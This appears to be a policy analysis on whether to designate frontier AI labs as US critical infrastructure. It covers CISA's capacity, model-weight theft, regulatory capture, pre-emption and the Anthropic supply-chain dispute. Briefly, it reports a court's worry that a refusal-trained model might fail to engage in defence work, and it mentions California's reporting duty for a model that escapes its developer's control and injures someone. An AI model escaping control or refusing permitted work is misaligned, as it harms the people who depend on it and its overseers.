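CISA has also played a small part in recent AI policy. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reports that CISA did not get initial access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, although other agencies did. It had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. An industry source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game" when the White House discussed such models with technology companies. If designation made CISA the labs' protector, it would start out knowing less about their products than some other agencies.

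Supporters reply that CISA has begun to recover, and that the president could give the job to another agency, as Montgomery would for space. A draft of the executive order on frontier models assigned the Treasury Department to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, with CISA's help. Another agency might have more influence at the White House, but it would have less experience running a sector and would need new staff too.

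### The hiring drive and the 2027 budget

CISA lost about a third of its workforce in the first year of the second Trump administration. In June 2026 its acting director, Nick Andersen, announced a drive to hire 329 people, and later that month Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told lawmakers that the agency would recruit roughly 600 over the next year, according to MeriTalk. Mullin said CISA was "about half-staffed from what we need to be". Smalley (2026) reported in *CISA head says agency must change quickly* that about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances by September. More than 200 people had joined by late November.

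This is a real reversal, but it probably will not restore the old workforce. Axios describes the 766 posts that the 2027 budget would have removed as about a quarter of the staff, which implies a workforce of roughly 3,000. The third who left would be about 1,000 people, so 600 recruits would replace a little over half of them. The new staff also may not do stakeholder engagement, the work that matters most for a new sector. Andersen did not include it in his stated priorities, which are operations, cybersecurity, infrastructure security, emergency communications and regional field staff.

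Congress has been kinder to CISA than the president's budgets, though it has not yet settled how much the agency will get for 2027.

| Proposal | Funding for CISA |
|---|---|
| President's budget for 2026 | About $2.3 billion, a 17 percent cut |
| Appropriators' plan for 2026 | About $2.6 billion |
| President's budget for 2027 (April 2026) | Just over $2 billion, a $707 million cut |
| House committee bill for 2027 (June 2026) | A cut of roughly 10 percent |
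| Senate committee bill for 2027 (November 2026) | About $2.68 billion |

The House figure comes from Representative Ed Case of Hawaii, who voted against the bill partly for this reason, according to Maui Now's *Case votes against DHS spending bill* (2026). Representative Mark Amodei, who chairs the subcommittee that wrote the bill, defended the smaller budget in *Amodei Remarks at FY27 Homeland Security Bill Subcommittee Markup*. He said CISA had strayed from the authority Congress gave it, and that the bill removed duplicate contracts and positions while still investing in staff who deal with cyber threats. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own text on 12 November.

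The two chambers still have to agree. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the financial year began on 1 October. A stopgap law keeps military construction funding largely at 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), and it probably does much the same for CISA. The law expires on 11 December, but another stopgap is possible, according to Neenan's *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027* (2026). Stopgap laws usually prevent agencies from starting new programmes, so if the president designated AI this month, CISA would probably have to support the new sector with the staff and money it already has.

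CISA's weak staffing is a stronger reason not to rely on designation for protection than not to designate AI labs at all. The agency's headcount fell by a third in one year and may partly recover in the next, and a new sector would probably outlast both changes. A president who waits for a strong CISA before adding a sector could wait a long time. But a lab that needs protection in 2027 would get only what CISA can provide that year.

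### How the partnership councils ended and returned

The clearest recent example of a label without substance involves all 16 existing critical infrastructure sectors. Federal law normally requires committees that advise the government to meet in public and keep public records. Companies will not describe their security weaknesses under those conditions, so for nearly two decades the Department of Homeland Security used an exemption authorised by Congress. It met with companies through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), in which each sector had a council that companies largely organised themselves.

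Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended CIPAC in March 2025. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), published by FDD, the think tank where Montgomery works, reports that the oil and gas industry stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until it got its legal protection back. Every sector stayed on the official list throughout, so for about 15 months a company could belong to a critical infrastructure sector whose council had no protected forum for advising the government.

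Some cooperation with companies continued through separate centres run by CISA, the Energy Department and the NSA. A former CISA official notes this in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, but says that none of the centres replaced the steady contact of the sector councils. He also admits that the old councils' membership could stagnate, their advice varied in quality, and new members faced barriers that differed from sector to sector.

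The replacement, ANCHOR-CI, began on 1 July 2026 and will run for at least two years. It keeps the exemption from the open-meetings law, although the public can still request records under the Freedom of Information Act. It has four kinds of council:

- sector councils, which continue the old ones
- cross-sector councils, for threats that affect several sectors at once
- industry councils, for industries that do not fit neatly into a single sector
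- regional councils.

CISA's director now approves the members of all of them and can remove members of the sector councils.

The industry councils matter most for labs. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* lists cloud providers, space companies, data centres and advanced technology firms among the businesses that have long not fit clearly into any sector. Supporters of several of these industries have asked for new sectors to cover them, and the government has in effect offered the industries council seats instead.

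Matt Hayden, the former assistant secretary, told CyberScoop that CISA's director can now add individual companies to existing sectors. He may have meant a narrower power mentioned in published descriptions of the July notice, which lets the director appoint additional participants to the councils. A lab could then join a council, but its legal status would not change, so it would not become subject to the incident reporting law or gain a lead agency. If Hayden meant a broader power, the government could add OpenAI or Anthropic to an existing sector individually and would have much less need for a new one.

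A council seat would still give a lab a good part of what designation is supposed to provide, including confidential talks, threat briefings and contact with other companies. This supports the critics, because it makes the label less necessary. But a seat is easier to lose. Congress never wrote CIPAC into law, and one secretary was able to close it. A statute sets the duties of lead agencies, so those duties remain when the secretary changes, even if an agency performs them badly.

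The new system also depends on trust in CISA, which the agency has not yet rebuilt. FDD wants the agency to publish its rules for choosing members and let sectors nominate their own representatives. The HSToday article makes a similar point about the councils' independence. Its author, Kelly Murray, used to run CISA's chemical security office and now directs a nonprofit that wants a part in cross-sector work, so she has an interest in how the councils develop. The concern for a lab is that it would be telling CISA, and rivals CISA had chosen as members, about weaknesses that a foreign state would want to know about.

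### Whether theft can meet the legal definition

A spy who copies a lab's weights causes neither the incapacity nor the destruction that the 2001 definition requires. Some critics would therefore call designation symbolic even with a strong agency and a generous budget, because the government would be protecting labs from being disabled or destroyed rather than from theft.

On a plain reading of the definition, harm done with a stolen copy of a model does not make the original critical, even though that harm could be debilitating. Suppose that a foreign service steals a model that is good at finding software flaws, removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down part of the power grid. The infrastructure that has been disabled is the grid, which is already on the list, while the lab's original model still works. If an asset qualified whenever a copy of it could help someone disable something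 else, the definition would also cover commercial hacking tools and the engineering drawings of every dam.

A theft could lead to incapacity more directly if the lab had to shut down afterwards. A company may take its systems offline to remove an intruder, and the government might ask it to. But the lab would have some control over the timing, and many customers could move to a rival in the meantime. The shutdown would count as debilitating only if it were long or the customers were unusually dependent on the lab.

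Someone could also argue that theft disables the control over a model even if the model still works. Similarly, an encryption key still decrypts data after a thief copies it, but it has stopped working as a protection. Some labs limit their most dangerous models to approved users, and they would permanently lose that control if a foreign actor obtained the weights. Because the statute covers virtual systems, an official could describe this loss as the incapacity of a system for controlling access. The argument is plausible for a few restricted models but weak for a model that anyone can use for a monthly fee, although theft would also remove the safeguards on that model.

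The simplest answer is that theft does not have to meet the definition, because a lab that qualified on the risk of an outage would also have a lead agency for theft. Existing sectors work this way. Weapons factories are critical because the country needs them to keep running, but officials also worry about foreign agents copying the designs. In the communications sector, Chinese hackers stole recordings of calls in the Salt Typhoon campaign without cutting off anyone's service.

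Most of the evidence that an outage would be debilitating comes from cloud computing. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Middle East. One strike barely affected services, but the other left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi unable to use transport, food delivery and financial services, according to Montgomery. Those services failed because their ordinary software ran in the building, and they might not have failed if they had lost only access to an AI model. A strike on one data centre also leaves a model intact if copies of its weights exist elsewhere. The case for designating AI labs is currently weaker than the case for designating the cloud companies that host them, though it will strengthen as hospitals, banks and the armed forces build models into urgent work.

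None of this is likely to stop a president from designating AI labs, because the president chooses the sectors and could cite the possibility of outages. The mismatch will probably matter more afterwards, when the lead agency decides what to work on. Andersen sensibly says that government and industry must direct limited resources to the most significant potential consequences. But an agency that measures consequences by loss of service will tend to put data centres ahead of the places where model weights are stored.

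Measures against outages can even make theft easier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab keeps its weights at one site, with a 5 percent chance each year of a serious outage and a 2 percent chance that someone steals the weights. It then copies the weights to two more sites with the same risks. If the risks at each site are independent, the chance that all three have a serious outage in the same year is about 0.01 percent. But a thief needs to succeed at only one site, so the annual chance of theft rises from 2 percent to almost 6 percent. A lead agency that rewarded the lab for its backups would protect it better against drones while increasing the risk from spies.

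A president could avoid much of this with careful drafting. The directive could list the theft of model weights among the risks the lead agency must manage, and require the agency to assess how well labs keep secrets in addition to how quickly they recover. Both steps are possible without changing the statutory definition, but they would require staff who understand the subject.

### Whether a label can win money later

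Supporters' broadest reply to all three complaints is that a label can create a constituency for money and powers, which may follow even though the directive contained neither. Once a sector exists, its companies have a council through which to press for help, its lead agency has a duty to cite when it asks for staff, and committees in Congress have an official to question about results. Cavanaugh, who opposes a space sector, describes this as what its supporters hope for. *Time to designate space systems as critical infrastructure*, by Cilluffo and Montgomery, says that the executive branch must designate space and that Congress must give the lead agency the resources to do the job.

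The response to CIPAC's closure offers some support for this. Established sectors evidently have people who will defend them. Members of Congress and companies objected as soon as Noem closed CIPAC. Industry representatives testifying to a House committee urged the department to replace it, and a new secretary eventually did. Congress also declined to make the deep cut to CISA that the president proposed for 2026.

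Critical infrastructure sectors have had less success in getting more than the designation itself. A 2023 GAO report found that lead agencies did not have enough funding for their mission, even though many of their sectors had been on the list for a decade or longer. John Katko, a former chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, used to say that CISA should be a $5 billion agency, and it has about half that. The communications sector includes some of the country's largest companies, yet its public plan is more than ten years old. If sixteen sectors could not win adequate budgets for their lead agencies, a seventeenth may not do much better, although election systems are a more encouraging example for supporters of designation.

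AI labs might do better than most designated industries. They have more money than many of them, and the White House already consults technology companies about what the newest models can do. But the labs can therefore lobby for help now, without being designated a sector, and a constituency can form before designation, as it did in the space industry. Designation would add most if it created a constituency of officials inside the government whose careers depended on the labs being secure.

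Even then, the money would take time to improve security. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a lab would need at least five years to reach SL5, so a sector that won proper funding in its third year could still help with the later part of that work, but would do very little about a theft in the first year.

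## Prestige, government favour and shelter from regulation

Some critics suspect that designation would benefit the labs more than the public. A designated lab would gain the standing of a power utility without taking on a utility's duties. It could call itself vital to the nation, and officials might then find it harder to investigate it, regulate it or refuse its requests.

Few people seem to have made this charge about designating AI labs in particular. It mostly extends complaints from related debates. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture by the leading labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), but he was talking about closer scrutiny of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the government has begun to bail out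 AI firms, citing subsidies and tax credits. Yinuo Geng's warning that federal support could weaken competition concerned the designation of cloud companies. Testing the charge against AI labs means asking whether designation would confer each of the possible favours.

### What regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture is the steering of public policy toward the interests of the industry it is meant to govern. The idea is usually credited to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article.

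He listed four things that an industry may want from the state: money, control over the entry of rivals, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. An industry with enough political power usually prefers control over entry to cash, because cash would attract new firms that would take a share of it. American oil refiners, for example, got import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners.

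By this reasoning, designation offers a leading lab little advantage, and much less than a place on a short list of favoured companies would. It mainly provides services, such as threat briefings and help after an attack, that every firm in the sector could request. ARI's broad definition of the sector would include thousands of firms.

Stigler's point about substitutes fits the labs better. Open-weight models compete with the closed models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so rules that burden open models help both companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that after releasing a model's weights, a developer cannot withdraw access or update the safeguards, according to Axios. He could be right about the danger even though his company would profit from such rules, so knowing who benefits from a policy is not enough to show capture.

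Stigler also claimed too much, as a ProMarket commentary on the article notes. His evidence was narrower than his thesis. For instance, he found that in the early 1930s, states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where railways made longer hauls, on which trucks competed less. This is good evidence that interest groups influenced one kind of rule, but not that most regulation works that way.

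Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define capture more strictly, counting a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. They interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy, who worried mostly about weak or missing regulation and less about rules that keep out competitors. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, for example by steering discussion toward some risks and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying.

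The same paper lists an agency without the money to enforce its policies as one possible result of capture. Designation with a weak lead agency would resemble that result, but it would count as capture only if the labs had worked to keep the agency weak. The recent cuts to CISA came from the president's budgets, and nothing suggests that the labs asked for them.

Prestige can help a company set the agenda. Matt Hayden told Johnson that designation identifies an industry as "a component of a national critical function". A lab could cite that status in every argument over a new rule. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, and the national interest was among the most common justifications. The study did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so the count mainly shows what reporters covered. But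 it suggests that companies already appeal to the national interest without an official label.

A lead agency could also come to depend on the companies it deals with. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know little about a fast-moving technology rely on the expertise of the dominant companies, which have their own interests. CISA would be exposed to this risk, since it knows less about frontier models than some other agencies do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also raises the risk of capture but notes that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulation instead of seeking new barriers against rivals. If so, how the labs used an AI sector once it existed would matter more than whether they had lobbied for it.

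### Confidentiality and private meetings

Designation would be a source of few favours by itself, because most of them rest on other laws.

| Possible favour | Legal basis | Would the label alone confer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality for security information | Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | In part: labs may qualify already, but the label would make it easier to show |
| Protected meetings with officials and rivals | Homeland Security Act, through ANCHOR-CI | No: some councils are open to firms outside the sectors |
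| Faster permits and priority for power | Permitting laws, executive orders and state utility rules | No |
| Harsher penalties for protest | State criminal law | No, unless a state ties its law to the federal list |
| Freedom from state AI laws | An act of Congress | No |
| Rescue from financial failure | Congress, or an agency with existing lending powers | No, but it could change what lenders expect |

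The confidentiality rule covers protected critical infrastructure information, or PCII. A company that voluntarily gives CISA information about the security of critical infrastructure can ask for this status. If CISA grants it, the public cannot get the information through freedom of information requests, and regulators cannot use it against the company. If the company submitted the information in good faith, nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. A federal employee who leaks it can go to prison.

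Keeping a lab's reports to the government confidential is a real benefit to the lab, and it also serves the public. A lab that finds a hole in its defences will be more willing to tell the government if the report cannot turn up in a newspaper or a shareholder's lawsuit. A company might submit embarrassing facts to bury them. The law limits this risk by protecting only the submission, so a regulator or litigant can still obtain the same facts from the company by other lawful means, such as a subpoena.

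PCII protection depends on the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure, not the list of sectors, so a lab can apply today but must persuade CISA that its systems qualify. Designation would make CISA easier to persuade. Designation would probably not help a lab hide evidence that its model gives dangerous answers, because PCII protection covers information about infrastructure security. Such evidence might count as security information, though, if the model gave those answers because an attacker had tampered with it.

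The closed meetings of the ANCHOR-CI councils raise a similar concern. Companies have good reason to discuss their weaknesses in private, but less justification for privacy when they discuss which security standards the government should impose. Officials could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by drafting standards in public, even if they hear about threats in private.

### Permits, power and protest

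ARI expects the lead agency for an AI sector to coordinate faster permits, but the government already offers these without designation. An executive order of July 2025 set out to speed federal permits for large data centres and told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for qualifying projects. More recently, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a rule on permits for some sources of air pollution, such as the diesel generators that many data centres use. The rule would let states decide how much say the public gets. Critics say this would let builders avoid public disclosure before construction, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

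State governments, by contrast, have become less favourable to data centres. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, tracks data-centre bills for an environmental justice group. About 11 percent of the 473 bills in the 2026 legislatures would create or increase incentives, compared with about 32 percent of the 308 bills in his earlier review. California has since enacted seven laws on data centres' use of electricity, water and land. They include disclosure requirements and measures to make technology companies pay for grid upgrades, according to CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities*.

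Designation would not exempt a data centre from any of this. Many existing critical infrastructure sites need local permits, and their owners often fail to get them. Priority for power during a shortage could be a more valuable favour. A 2025 Texas law requires very large new electricity users to let the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency, with exceptions for certain critical customers defined in state rules. A lab could cite a federal designation when asking Texas for an exception, but Texas could refuse.

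The protest penalties also come from state law. After the 2016 demonstrations against the Dakota Access oil pipeline, more than a dozen states raised the penalties for trespassing on or damaging critical infrastructure. Oklahoma was the first, in 2017, making it a felony to enter a protected site intending to damage it. An organisation that conspires with trespassers there can face ten times the individual fine. In 2018, Louisiana made unauthorised entry to protected sites punishable by up to five years in prison.

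These laws mostly list the kinds of facility they protect, such as pipelines, refineries and power stations. A new federal sector would not add AI data centres to those lists unless a legislature had written its law to follow the federal list. Otherwise, the legislature would have to add them itself. But the federal label would give the industry an argument for adding them. The industry would have reason to use it, since Americans oppose a new data centre in their area by more than two to one, according to a CBS News/YouGov poll.

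Civil liberties groups have objected to the pipeline laws because they can punish peaceful protest more harshly than ordinary trespass law does. The same objection would apply if such laws covered a data centre in a residential area. Stopping saboteurs is a legitimate aim, but states already have laws against sabotage, and peaceful protesters who block a gate do not help foreign intelligence services.

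### Pre-emption of state AI laws

Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, is the favour the industry has sought most openly. Just before a March 2025 deadline for comments on the president's AI plan, OpenAI proposed that companies could volunteer their models for federal review in return for protection from liability, including "preemption from state based regulations that focus on frontier model security" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that part of the incentive "ought to be that you don't have to go through the state stuff".

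Other organisations took positions similar to OpenAI's. Just Security found that submissions to the White House from companies, universities and advocacy groups shared several themes, including pre-emption, energy and export controls.

Pre-empting state laws is defensible because a model released in California is available in every other state, and fifty sets of tests would waste effort without making anyone much safer. Whether pre-emption serves the public depends on what replaces those laws. The 2025 proposal would have replaced mandatory rules with voluntary reviews, which is close to an outcome that Wei and colleagues list as regulatory capture, in which weak federal policy overrides the states.

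OpenAI has since offered more, in a 2026 framework that would require a federal evaluation before a company releases a frontier model. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a security think tank, notes in its comments on the framework that the evaluators could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. An understaffed agency would miss more deadlines, so the requirement would constrain developers less. The framework also describes pre-emption in much more detail than the tests or the thresholds for applying them.

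Designating AI labs as critical infrastructure would not pre-empt state laws, because the president cannot override a state law by adding an industry to a list. Congress can do so by statute, and an agency can sometimes do so by rule if Congress has given it the power. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a draft federal law to replace them. An order of this kind does not repeal state laws, although Birhane and colleagues describe a presidential order as "banning" state AI regulation.

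Designation would not reduce a lab's duties under the two state laws that matter most for frontier labs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. State laws like these protect whistleblowers and require developers to report incidents and publish reports that include assessments of a model's risks, according to Third Way, a centrist think tank.

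The California law contains one narrow link to federal rules. The state's emergency services office may accept a federal incident-reporting requirement in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. A lab that came under CIRCIA could ask California to accept its reports to CISA. California would have good grounds to refuse, because CIRCIA covers cyber incidents, while the state's requirement also covers a model that escapes its developer's control and injures someone.

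A lab could not use PCII to avoid the state duties. CISA would have to keep the lab's submission confidential, but California could still require the lab to report the same incident to the state.

The label might have some political effect, because a member of Congress who favours federal pre-emption of state law could argue that critical national infrastructure should follow a single set of national rules. Existing critical infrastructure sectors are an awkward precedent for this argument, since states regulate insurers, electricity sales and much of the water supply.

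### The backstop dispute and the expectation of rescue

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a *Wall Street Journal* event that the company hoped banks, private investors and perhaps the government would help it finance its chips. She spoke of a government "backstop" or guarantee that would make borrowing cheaper. After a hostile reaction, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had muddied her point.

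Sacks replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major frontier companies, and if one failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that made bad decisions. He acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States.

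OpenAI had asked for public money in other forms. In a letter to the White House science office nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI (2025) presented AI as critical to the country's national interests and welcomed federal steps to speed up energy projects. The company also wanted to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI infrastructure. The credit, worth up to 35 percent of an investment, would lower construction costs but would not oblige the government to rescue the company. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* called the request an attempt to present corporate expansion as national security.

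AI Now blurs the distinction between a bailout and a subsidy. It defines a bailout as government support for a company or industry "to prevent its collapse", and then says that one has already started. Its examples are federal investments in AI companies, tax credits and other help for data centres. People can object to these as subsidies, but they go to companies that are growing quickly, so they do not meet AI Now's own definition of a bailout.

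Designation would not give a lab any right to a rescue. The government saved the insurer AIG and the carmaker General Motors in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 by using the Federal Reserve's lending powers and a fund that Congress had created, neither of which depended on a list of critical infrastructure sectors.

Even without any legal basis, an expectation of government rescue can still make borrowing cheaper for a lab. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab borrows $10 billion, and lenders see a 10 percent chance each year that it will default and cost them half of what they lent. They expect to lose $500 million a year, and charge interest to cover it. If designation persuades them that the government would repay them after one default in four, their expected loss falls to $375 million a year. Lenders competing for the lab's business could pass the $125 million difference on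 to it through lower interest, without any vote in Congress.

Nobody knows whether designation would change lenders' minds this much. The effect would probably be small for a sector with thousands of firms, and larger for a published list of a few supposedly indispensable companies. As Sacks argues, an industry can be critical even though no single company in it is, because customers can move to a rival. A directive that made AI a critical infrastructure sector could state this plainly, and add that designation implies no financial support.

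### Designation with duties and without them

Companies have been selective about which designations they welcome, which suggests that designation is not mainly a favour. When President Obama set the current sectors in February 2013, he also signed Executive Order 13636 on cybersecurity. Section 9 required the Department of Homeland Security to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. The order also required regulators to check whether their existing cyber rules were adequate given those risks.

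Technology firms won an exemption that barred the department from identifying "commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services" under section 9 of the order. The companies remained in the information technology sector and kept its council and access to federal help, but their products stayed off the list most likely to lead to regulation. A lab today could have relied on the same wording, because a chatbot looks like a consumer service and access to a model through a business account looks like a commercial product.

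In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, CSC 2.0's congressional predecessor, proposed a legal category of "systemically important critical infrastructure". Companies in it would get more intelligence, more federal help and some protection from liability, and in return would have to meet higher security requirements. The version that the House of Representatives passed in 2022, as part of the annual defence bill, would have let CISA identify systemically important companies and collect information about their critical assets and suppliers.

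Industry groups, including banking associations, opposed the provision, arguing that companies with existing regulators would have to report the same things twice. Congress left it out of the final act. The objection was reasonable for banks, whose inspectors already ask about their cybersecurity, but it would be much less convincing from an AI lab, because no federal agency inspects how labs protect their model weights.

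These two episodes support part of the critics' case. Companies accepted a status that brought them help and resisted versions that could burden them. But most businesses would do the same, and the episodes don't show that the status without burdens was worth much, since a company may accept a label simply because it has no reason to refuse it.

The labs' lobbying suggests that they do not value the label highly. OpenAI has focused on pre-emption, electricity and tax credits. Anthropic suggested a limited version of the status in 2023 but has since asked for more specific help. The campaign for a new sector comes mainly from Americans for Responsible Innovation and the American Security Project, which also want enforceable standards. If designation offered valuable shelter from regulation, the labs would probably be lobbying for it harder than the groups that want to regulate them.

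The labs also differ in how they respond to duties. Anthropic endorsed the California law before the governor signed it, and its 2026 proposals would require it to hire outside evaluators. Self-interest is still hard to rule out, because a large company can afford evaluators that a small rival cannot. A government could test the labs by offering the benefits and duties together and seeing which companies still want them.

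### What closeness to government cost Anthropic

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that closeness to the government does not always help a lab, though critics of designation sometimes write as if it does. Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, and it held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Its terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

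The government responded by treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, under laws meant to keep compromised products out of official systems. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that on 27 February President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they intended to remove the company from the federal supply chain. Hegseth issued a formal finding on 3 March. The Pentagon then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

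No American company had publicly received this label before Anthropic, according to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. Anthropic's executives said the label could cost the company billions of dollars in lost business and reputational damage.

Hegseth had acted under two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, threw out the designation under the first. That law requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that it did not cover a supplier openly enforcing its contract terms. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public views, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

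Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. This law refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

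Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security, and that Congress had passed the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries. The technology industry shares some of her concern. CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* adds that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants.

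Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small number of cases to base a prediction on. For now the exclusion from defence work stands, even though Anthropic won in California.

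Membership of a critical infrastructure sector would not have protected Anthropic, because the supply-chain law makes no exception for designated industries. It might even have helped the government's argument. The Pentagon worried that it would come to depend on a model whose maker could limit what it did, and if the president officially called the company vital, the government would be saying that it depends on that company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly argues that a lab that says its model is too dangerous for general release has already conceded the main premise for state control.

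The dispute grew out of a large defence contract, not from designation, which creates no such contract. A lab that sold nothing to the government would have had less to lose. But the dispute shows that officials can treat a leading lab harshly, which counts against the idea that the whole industry has captured the government.

Favour can also be selective. Wei and colleagues list enforcement biased toward some firms as a possible result of regulatory capture, and a new sector would give officials more benefits to hand out or withhold. If a lab angered the administration, for example, CISA's director could remove it from its sector council, and the lab would lose the warnings that came with the seat while its competitors kept theirs.

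## Whether designation would keep new competitors out

Critics who fear entrenchment think designation would protect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from newer rivals. Unlike regulatory capture, this could happen without lobbying. Security duties might cost small firms more relative to their size, established labs might get better access to intelligence and officials, and customers or investors might treat the status as an endorsement. Designation brings no duties by itself, so on its own it could affect only access and reputation. Compliance costs would follow only if Congress or an agency later added a mandate.

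### Better access and a misleading seal

Threat intelligence is most useful to a lab that has staff with clearance to read it and engineers with time to act on it. A new lab with 60 employees may have neither. A lead agency with few staff would also tend to call the companies it already knows. Firms with council seats could comment early on draft standards and would have a reason to recommend controls they have already bought.

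Access to federal services could also help entrants. The services Johnson describes are often free, and they are worth more to a start-up with two security engineers than to Google. If every firm in the sector could use them, designation might narrow the gap between large and small labs. But ARI would give priority for federal resources to the companies whose failure would do the most damage. Although that makes sense for limiting damage, the scarcest help would go to the companies that can best afford their own.

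Customers may mistake designation for a seal of approval. Nobody inspects a company before its industry joins the list of critical infrastructure sectors, so membership is no evidence of good security. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers may not know this. Under ARI's broad definition, an entrant could at least claim the same status as OpenAI. A shorter list of systemically important companies would include OpenAI but not the entrant. Customers could easily take this to mean that OpenAI is more secure, although the list would be based on how much harm a company's failure would cause, not how well the company protects itself. CISA could reduce the problem by keeping the list confidential and forbidding companies to advertise their place on it.

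The closest measured evidence on investors comes from banks that lenders expected the government to rescue because they seemed too big to fail. A 2014 GAO report compared what large and small American banks paid to borrow through bonds, using 42 versions of a statistical model that adjusted for credit risk. Large banks paid less than small ones in all 42 versions for 2008 and 2009, but paid more in over half of them for 2011 to 2013. The International Monetary Fund, using other methods, estimated in the same year that the advantage was still worth up to $70 billion to the largest American banks in 2011 and 2012. Large banks clearly had an advantage during the financial crisis, but its size afterwards depends heavily on how economists measure it.

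Little of this carries over to a new AI sector. Large and small banks belonged to the same financial services sector, so sector membership cannot explain why some borrowed more cheaply. Lenders were responding to the banks' size and to recent rescues, and no government has rescued an AI lab. Labs also raise much of their money from shareholders, who often lose most of their investment even when a government saves the company.

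### A fixed cost for a large lab and a small one

The burden of a security duty is its annual cost divided by the company's revenue. Part of the cost is fixed, such as designing an isolated network. The rest grows with the company, because a larger lab has more staff to vet and more data centres to guard. If the fixed part is F, the growing part is a share v of revenue, and revenue is R, then:

burden = F/R + v

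Only the ratio of fixed cost to revenue (F/R) differs between a large lab and a small one, so the barrier to entry depends on how much of the cost is fixed.

There seems to be no public estimate of what SL4 or SL5, the two highest of RAND's security levels, would cost a lab, so all the figures in the table are invented. They assume a fixed cost of $50 million a year and ignore the costs that grow with revenue.

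| Company | Annual revenue | Burden if every lab has the duties | Burden if duties begin at $1 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | $40 billion | 0.125% | 0.125% |
| Growing lab | $1 billion | 5% | 5% |
| Entrant | $200 million | 25% | 0% |

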